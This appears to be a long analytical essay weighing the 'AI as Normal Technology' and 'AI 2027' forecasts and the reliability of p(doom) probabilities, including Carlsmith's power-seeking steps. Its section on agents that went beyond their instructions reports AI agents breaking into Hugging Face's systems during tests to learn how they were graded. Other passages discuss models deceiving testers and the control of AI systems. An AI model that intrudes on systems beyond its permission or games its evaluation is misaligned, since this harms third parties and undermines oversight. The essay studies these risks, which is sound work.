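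Supervision costs money, but Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will pay for it because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main evidence is the driverless car industry. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads on safety and has done well commercially. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its driverless car unit. But a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example is at least as much evidence for regulation as for market forces. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets are not always enough. They say social media companies have arguably neglected safety, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

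Narayanan and Kapoor also answer a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. They argue that if a shop assistant robot stole paperclips because it was asked to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good reply to the fear of a system that takes orders too literally, but it doesn't address a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they consider it an engineering problem because testers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

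### The AI Futures Project's reply

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also wrote the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues agree that hospitals and factories may adopt AI slowly, but they don't think this matters much. In their scenario, the important users are the AI companies themselves, the government and the armed forces. An AI company knows its own models well, faces little regulation, and can use a new model for research as soon as it is ready. Capabilities could therefore rise very quickly while most workplaces stayed the same. The resulting system could then help with the slower steps, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

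Writers at the AI Futures Project also think Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at unusually cautious users. Their Knight essay cites courts, insurers and hospitals, most of which still make predictions with decades-old statistical methods. But any doctor can open a chatbot without waiting for the hospital to approve and install it, as it must with a sepsis alarm. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

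Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures lump together very different uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also think this use is sensible, since even an unreliable assistant can catch a mistake. The two studies evidently measured different things, and neither shows whether doctors have handed over decisions they used to make themselves.

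Alexander and his colleagues are equally unpersuaded by the example of driverless cars, which have progressed slowly. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, they argue, so learning to drive can't inherently require two decades of trial and error. They attribute the difference to data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example, and see no reason why AI should stay worse at this than people. A commenter on their essay objected that evolution may have given people most of what they need to drive, in which case a few months of practice understates how much learning is involved. But even if the commenter is right, an AI system might similarly carry skills over from one task to another.

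The reply compares controlling AI to guarding against spies. In ordinary computer security, you can assume that your own spam filter isn't working against you. An intelligence agency can't assume this of its employees, so it has to worry about their loyalty however good its passwords are. The AI Futures Project thinks the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend will work on AI of roughly human ability and will give people useful time, but that a much more capable system will eventually defeat them.

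Competition could weaken these safeguards earlier. When xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update, the company took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. This is some evidence against the claim that firms won't deploy what they can't control, though a chatbot has much less power than a system that runs a power station. The Knight essay also leaves out military AI, which is a more serious gap. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that military AI involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. But the American armed forces buy AI from the same companies as everybody else, and a government that fears falling behind China may hesitate to restrain those companies.

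Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they felt the two sides were talking past each other. The AI Futures Project regards self-improvement as the central disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the software, so a better design can't remove them. For example, a faster research program still has to wait for the results of a drug trial. In a footnote, however, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

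### What both teams accept

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, including Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points on which they agree. The text came out of a two-day workshop where some of them tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed.

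Both teams use "strong AGI" for a system that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Until such a system exists, both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over each one, and research to speed up only moderately because other parts of the process will limit it. They agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

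That concession is smaller than it may seem, because they don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They believe it would need long experience in the real world, which would slow its arrival, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, while his co-authors gave 2033 and 2035. All three dates were later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier.

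This agreement makes much of the evidence since then less useful for choosing between the teams. Both thought AI might match the best people on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on that test in September 2026 was consistent with both teams' views. Both also said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

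Both teams also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that tests often miss misaligned behaviour, and that companies should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also think a rapid, secret increase in capabilities would be dangerous, and want companies to tell the public what their models can do and what has gone wrong.

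### How fast the economy is changing

American firms have adopted AI steadily rather than suddenly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. The survey counts a firm that has tried a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so it measures how widely firms use AI better than how deeply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

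Programming is a better test of the claim that new abilities take time to become useful products, because programmers adopted AI early and in large numbers. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A company that writes code faster evidently still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it.

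This evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion well, but it is only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's view, which also expects gradual diffusion until strong AGI arrives. In the project's scenario, the Census figures could look ordinary until shortly before AI changed the world. The figures from inside AI companies are more informative.

### AI that speeds up AI research

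In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

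These figures measure how much work AI does, but they don't show how much it speeds up research. If a thousand AI researchers are waiting for the same computers to finish an experiment, another thousand won't help much. Cunningham and colleagues are economists led by a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents. They try to work out when the process would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and computers.

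Their condition is the product of three numbers:

- the return to research, which is the growth in the efficiency of algorithms divided by the growth in research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort when models become slightly more capable;
- the increase in capability when algorithms become slightly more efficient.

If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one and progress accelerates. If it is less than 1, the effect fades.

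They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and estimate the third number at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

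Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with progress over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no help at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching 15% would have required staff to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and that speeding up engineers' tasks speeds up research by less, because research also needs computers.

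I think the gap between the observed 9% and the 15% threshold is less reassuring than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly progress in algorithms as high as tenfold. If progress were that fast and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the observed 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster lately, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, and this would push the threshold back up. The 9% is also an average, so the current figure would be higher if most of the gain came from the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it is rising. Their conclusion that the process doesn't yet sustain itself is reasonable, but it could easily be wrong or soon go out of date.

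Their model also shows why complete automation might not lead to an explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. New ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one of them. The total falls by almost half, and then progress stalls until something improves the other step. Companies would see a spurt of growth and might mistake it for the beginning of an explosion.

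AI progress could also accelerate in only some fields. A program's speed can be measured quickly, but a plan to reorganise a hospital's wards takes longer to check. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to advance quickly in programming and mathematics than in everything at once. In that case the AI Futures Project would be right about the laboratories, while Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about most of the economy. Even so, the danger might grow, because breaking into computer systems also takes programming skill.

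### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. The largest such incident was the intrusion at Hugging Face. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that it involved more than 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published in September, explains that the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

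People disagreed about whom or what to blame. OpenAI called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hendrix (2026) noted in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers took this as an attempt to shift responsibility from the company's executives and engineers to its models. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure their abilities. Olson adds that the company had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. She criticizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation whose members felt frustration and made sacrifices, since there is no evidence that they felt anything.

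These details support the distinction between capability and power. The same models in a properly isolated system could not have reached Hugging Face, however skilled they were. Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods of control would have prevented the intrusion. But they disagree with security experts who think old precautions are enough. They say controlling more capable agents will take further research, better tools and changes in how AI companies run themselves. They also want the companies to be liable for what their agents do.

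The incidents are harder to reconcile with some of the conclusions Narayanan and Kapoor drew from the distinction. They had written that the risks of AI arise when somebody deploys it, not while a company is developing it. Yet these agents did their damage during internal tests, before any customer had used them. One could count an internal test as deployment, but then deployment can be dangerous without customers or reorganised workplaces, so the slow diffusion of AI doesn't protect against that danger.

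OpenAI didn't decide to give its agents this much power either. The agents gained it by using a way out that OpenAI had left. Getting better at most skills, such as translating contracts, doesn't give a system more access to anything. Hacking is different because it consists of getting access that nobody meant to give. As agents get better at hacking, the gap between capability and power will narrow unless defences improve as quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that defences will keep up, given enough investment.

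The year's events gave mixed support to the claim that companies have good business reasons to control their AI. OpenAI did pause some training and cancel a release, at some expense to itself. But it acted after the intrusion, and Hugging Face, which had not agreed to the test, suffered the damage. This usually happens when a company can leave others to bear the harm from its poor safety, which is why liability might help.

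### What would change either side's mind

Strong AGI in widespread use by the mid-2030s would refute the normal-technology view, as Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed. Their confidence in control could look misplaced sooner, if an agent escaped from a company that had competently applied all the known controls. So could their belief in slow diffusion, if productivity jumped across many industries within a year or two of an advance in AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says Narayanan once said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Agents have come closer to this, but they still often fail at tasks they have completed before, so he could reasonably say it hasn't happened.

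In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The AI Futures Project doesn't predict a discontinuity, only growth so steep that institutions can't keep up. Unless Narayanan says how steep a rise counts as a discontinuity, he could treat any failure of the framework as an exception he had already allowed for.

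The strongest evidence against the AI Futures Project's view would be if AI took over nearly all the research at a leading company and capabilities kept improving at the old rate. That would mean experiments, computing or data had been the real constraint. A forecast date passing without strong AGI would be weaker evidence. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 leaves a 50% chance that strong AGI comes later, so his forecast could still have been reasonable if it hadn't arrived by 2031. If it hadn't arrived by 2045, however, all three authors' forecasts would be hard to defend.

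Outsiders could follow much of this if AI companies published how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for AI's share of that spending.

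## What an extinction probability could be based on

Anyone who estimates the risk of doom from AI first has to decide which event to forecast. Even a careful forecast with a clear date may count outcomes in which nobody dies. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He would very probably include a future in which people lived comfortably but permanently under AI systems they couldn't control. A commenter on an online draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointed out that a narrow category produces a low figure. For example, a dictator who used an obedient AI to kill everyone would count towards the risk from AI in general but not the risk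 from misaligned AI.

The forecaster must also state what she assumes people will do about the danger. A reader's comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why this is easy for asteroids. Human activity doesn't send asteroids towards the Earth, so astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision if nobody acts. If their estimate assumed a successful deflection, it would be close to zero, and a government might wrongly conclude that it needn't fund a deflection.

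AI has no such natural baseline, because if nobody did anything, there would be no AI and no risk. Customers want systems that do what they are told, so no company would follow the scenario forecasters can imagine, in which companies make AI more capable without making it easier to control. The commenter concludes that probabilities of extinction from AI are useless for policy.

Officials can estimate how many lives a seat-belt law would save by comparing a forecast with the law to one without it. They can do this even though nobody can say how many people would die on the roads if carmakers ignored safety altogether, because brakes are part of a car. A single p(doom) doesn't provide this comparison. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict laws, legislators can't use her figure as a reason not to pass them.

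### Counting past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, by deriving it from a theory, or by appealing to her own judgement. They think counting and theory both fail for extinction from AI, which would leave only judgement.

Estimating a probability by counting requires a *reference class*, the set of past cases in which to count how often the event happened. Coin tosses are the ideal case, because the next toss is like the earlier ones. For car accidents, an insurer could use drivers in the same city or drivers of the same age, and the choice might change the estimated risk by about 20%, which is still accurate enough for setting a premium.

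Political events are harder to classify. In 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but Tetlock pointed out that one could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. He defends the same approach for events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that all events are unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. If so, uniqueness alone isn't a reason to refuse to give a probability.

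Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is a matter of degree, but they place extinction from AI far beyond any of Tetlock's examples. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

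The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years, which suggests a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. But several other human species were alive when ours began to spread around the world, and all of them died out. Someone who thinks of AI as a more capable new species could therefore start from a risk near 100%.

Carlsmith discusses a similar comparison to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on more intelligent humans. He finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

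Sceptics have their own reference class, the many failed predictions of the end of the world. These failures are a good reason to distrust people who make such predictions, but they are a biased sample, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction.

### Deriving the risk from a model

A good enough theory of how an event comes about can replace a count of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, though nobody has seen one do so. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose, to use invented figures, that impacts releasing one unit of energy happen once a year, those releasing ten units every five years, and those releasing a hundred units every 25 years. If each further tenfold increase in energy also makes impacts five times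 rarer, an impact of a million units will happen about once every 15,600 years.

The astronomers also need to know how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide. The risk is then the frequency of impacts above that size.

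The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, applied the same method to terrorism to show how it can go wrong. Researchers had studied more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that deadlier attacks were rarer, in a regular pattern. Extending this pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years.

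As titotal says, there are good reasons not to take that number seriously. The trend holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, but the calculation extends it by another factor of ten million. The trend's steepness also changed during those 50 years, with its exponent varying between 1.5 and 3. Over a factor of ten million, that difference alone changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

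Extrapolating from small events to large ones is safer for asteroids than for terrorism, because large and small asteroids obey the same physics. Terrorists who wanted to kill everyone would probably use quite different methods from those who wanted to blow up a train. But even for asteroids, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would deflect a large one.

The nearest equivalent for AI starts from the human brain. Several forecasters have assumed that AGI would need about as much computing as a brain does, usually to help predict when someone could build it. But nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith cites figures of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a maximum firing rate of hundreds of times a second. Suppose a synapse performs one calculation whenever its neuron fires. If there are 10^14 synapses and neurons fire once a second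 on average, the brain performs 10^14 calculations a second. With 10^15 synapses and 200 firings a second, it performs 2 × 10^17, or 2,000 times as many.

A computer may not need to copy the brain's methods either, just as an aircraft doesn't need to flap its wings. More seriously, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a perfect answer wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the system.

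### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith tried to include the loss of control by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps. He is worried about AI systems that seek power because it would help them achieve their other aims, as money helps people with many different plans. The systems he has in mind can make plans, and they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He gave these probabilities for what will happen by 2070:

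- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
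- This loss of power is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Their product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for other routes to the same result. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't seem to have published new figures for the individual steps, so readers can't tell which ones he revised.

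He gives reasons for the probabilities but doesn't calculate them from data. In choosing 80%, for example, he allowed for the possibility that collections of specialised programs will do most of the work, leaving little need for systems that plan. He chose only 40% for the third step partly because he expects tests to reveal many problems before deployment, and because a system would need rather specific motives to fake good behaviour. On the fifth step, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

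Modest changes to these judgements have a large combined effect. Lowering every probability by a quarter, so that 40% becomes 30%, reduces the product to 0.9%, while raising every probability by a quarter, capped at 100%, increases it to about 16.5%, eighteen times the lower figure. It would be hard to prove that 40% is a better figure for the third step than 30% or 50%.

Estimates based on a chain of steps can also go wrong when people treat connected steps as independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, as titotal recalls. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. But surviving the early stages is evidence that a candidate has a better chance in the later ones.

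Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which in principle solves this problem, but he warns that people find it hard to imagine fully believing the earlier steps. For example, if AI systems had already seized enough power to do $1 trillion of damage, most people would probably have much less confidence in humanity's ability to control them.

He also warns that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Even with 90% for each of six steps, the product is only 53%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the report's structure may also bias estimates downwards, because it concentrates on avoiding a catastrophe rather than on reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state required six things, each 90% likely, there would be a 47% chance of never getting there.

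Using fewer steps can also distort the estimate, because it can hide how many things have to happen, as Carlsmith points out. He restated the argument with fewer steps, and again as an argument that humanity will be fine, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. This is a sensible precaution, but by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps, which may have influenced his other estimates.

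### Two ways to average

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* tries to account for how uncertain people are about each step. A health economist wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. They answered questions like Carlsmith's, but assumed somebody would invent AGI and left out disasters that people deliberately told it to cause. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together, repeating this 5,000 times.

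About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or more. Low answers have so much influence because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. If one step has a 10% chance, the product can't be higher than 10%, even if the others are certain. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results.

Suppose a forecaster is torn equally between a theory that puts the risk at 0.01% and another that puts it at 10%. The ordinary mean is 5%. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is only 0.3%. (The economist averaged odds instead of probabilities, but this makes almost no difference when the risks are so small.)

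She needs the ordinary mean for a decision she has to make now. If half of 10,000 ships are sound, each with a 0.01% chance of sinking, and half have a hidden crack and a 10% chance, about 500 ships, or 5%, will sink, nearly all of them cracked. An insurer who set premiums using the geometric mean would expect about 32 to sink and would soon go bankrupt.

The same applies to a chain of steps. Suppose there are two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. If the steps are independent, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, all equally likely. Three of the four are 9% or less, and the geometric mean is 9%, but the ordinary mean is 25%. Using 50% for each step also gives 25%, so uncertainty about the steps hasn't lowered the risk. In the economist's simulations, the ordinary mean was about 10%, or six times the headline figure.

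The risk can be even higher if the steps are connected. If the probabilities of both steps in the example had to be low together or high together, the ordinary mean would be 41%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that its method doesn't work if the steps are connected.

Geometric means are more defensible for combining the reports of several forecasters who have each settled on a probability. The essay is also right that an average can hide useful information. If a patient is equally likely to have a harmless illness or one that kills 10% of sufferers, her doctor should put her present risk of death at about 5%, but it would be better still to order a test that distinguishes the two. The essay similarly recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, since each would call for a different strategy.

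### When the model is wrong

All these calculations assume that the model has the right structure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says that forecasters must allow for errors in their assessments, and that this allowance often matters most when a risk is improbable but its consequences would be enormous. In the terrorism calculation, for example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the trend breaks down, perhaps because terrorists learn to engineer diseases, and that the risk of extinction would then be 1 in 10,000. That possibility adds 1 in a million to the total, more than 300 times the model's estimate of 3 in a billion.

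Almost all of the new total comes from two made-up numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who follows Bostrom's advice will end up guessing, since no one can use a model to estimate the probability that the same model is wrong.

They are right, but while doubts about a model can make a tiny risk estimate hundreds of times larger, they can't make a substantial one negligible unless the doubter is extremely confident that the model is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure that Carlsmith's whole picture is mistaken, and who thinks there would then be no risk, should still accept a risk of about 0.5% if she otherwise trusts his 5%.

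However, ignorance is not a good reason to choose a middling number. titotal imagines a man who knows little about supervolcanoes and modestly puts the chance of a massive eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modest guess is about 700 times too high.

The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. It then gave people examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Carlsmith had thought about the subject far longer than these respondents, but he also had to choose his numbers without data to check them against.

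### What the steps are good for

Dividing a forecast into steps can be useful even if the final probability is not reliable. Carlsmith says he gave numbers mainly because they communicate his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. The survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives some support for this. Self-described experts gave much the same answers as the whole group on most steps, but they put the chance that a dangerous AI would disempower nearly everyone at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group. Two people with very different totals might discover that they mainly disagree about whether humanity could contain a hostile system, and look for evidence about that.

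Researchers can also use the steps to organise what they know. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is organised around claims closely related to Carlsmith's, including that some AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and that some of these will seek power to achieve them.

Readers can also use the steps to interpret news. Companies now sell agents that make and carry out plans, so it is harder to doubt that someone will have a strong reason to build systems that plan. The intrusion at Hugging Face makes the fourth step easier to imagine, though OpenAI's agents did far less than $1 trillion of damage. The intrusion could also make the later steps less likely, because it was the kind of warning that Carlsmith hoped would lead people to correct such problems.

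Splitting a forecast into steps also makes it clearer what someone has to believe to defend an overall figure. To get 50% from six steps, a forecaster has to give each step a probability of about 89% on average. Another forecaster who treats the first two steps as certain but arrives at one in a million has to give the other four about 3% each on average. The first forecaster can reply that there are other routes to catastrophe, but should then describe them. The second should explain which of the four steps seem so implausible, and why.

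## The case for and against judgement-based probabilities

Carlsmith had nothing to count when he chose his probabilities, so he relied on his own judgement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls estimates of this kind "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor still largely agree with Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability for an event that can happen only once. But they think nobody has justified the forecasts of extinction from AI well enough for governments to rely on them. They accept that this could change, though they don't expect it to.

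A government that stopped a company from releasing an AI model because of a forecast would be limiting the company's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it would owe the company an explanation that a reasonable person couldn't simply reject. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby owes no such explanation, because anyone can ignore the odds. The requirement concerns legitimacy, so even an accurate forecast could fail it. Governments don't always meet it elsewhere. Central bankers raise interest rates partly on judgement, which costs borrowers money, but the public can at least compare their inflation forecasts with what later happened.

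### Alexander's defence

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) starts by arguing that it is hard to express probabilities in words. If experts conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, the same phrase also describes their chances of reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, even though a trip to Andromeda would require overturning known physics. Space agencies would plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, but "unlikely" could mean either.

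A misunderstanding from 1961 supports him. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts the episode. The report's author thought people would take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

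People can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They use the story to argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers, and officials turn those numbers back into vague fears. But they could see how far they disagreed with Khan only because she had given a number.

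Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. He compares a fair coin with one you suspect is biased, though you don't know towards which side. He then adds an unknown process with two groups of outcomes, one of which he has secretly labelled "heads". The chance of heads is 50% in all three cases, although you know far more about the fair coin. In the same way, a philosopher of religion and a teenager might both say they aren't sure whether God exists. Alexander says you can ask them if you want to know how much thought went into the answer.

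His remaining argument is about how well good forecasters do. Suppose the forecasting team Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters would give a similar figure, and the figure rises or falls sensibly with the news. An oil trader would do better over the years using such figures than picking numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason to deny that the 17% is the chance of impeachment.

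This is a strong argument for probabilities of impeachment, but most of it doesn't apply to extinction. Nobody can check whether extinctions given a 17% chance happen 17% of the time, and no trader can profit from the forecast over many repetitions. Informed people also don't arrive at similar figures. Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. That is a good reason for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, since people can then read his work to find out why, but it gives a legislature little reason to act on that figure.

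### What total ignorance implies

Alexander is probably wrong to say that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%.

With the mystery process, 50% is reasonable because you don't know which group of outcomes he has called heads. If he swapped the labels, your situation would be the same, so you have no reason to favour either. "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't destroy the world" aren't interchangeable in this way. Somebody could just as well list three possibilities: AI kills everyone, AI takes permanent control but leaves people alive, or neither happens. Assigning these equal probabilities gives a one-third chance of extinction.

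The problem gets worse when the period is divided into decades. Someone equally ignorant about every decade might say that if humanity is still here when a decade begins, there is a 50% chance that AI will destroy it before the decade ends. The chance of destruction by 2100 would then be 1 − 0.5^7.4, or over 99%. Asked directly about 2100, the same person would say 50%, and ignorance alone gives them no reason to prefer either answer.

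This doesn't defeat Alexander's wider case, because he immediately adds that nobody is so ignorant. We know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. But people who know a little still have the difficulty of deciding which possibilities to list. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* describes someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is. She could assign probabilities to her confused guesses, but she would do better to ask how the game works. Explicit probabilities help a poker player a great deal once she knows which hands are possible. The two sides disagree partly about whether anybody understands the future of AI that well.

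A 50% estimate can also come from long reflection. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, has argued about AI risk with dozens of opponents' positions in mind. His *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026) explains how that estimate affects his choices. A newspaper reader who saw only the number couldn't tell whether he had thought it through or just guessed.

### How finely people can judge

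Alexander says that rounding a superforecaster's probability of 23% to 20% would lose information. Friedman and colleagues tested a similar claim with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. In those forecasts, 1,832 people answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

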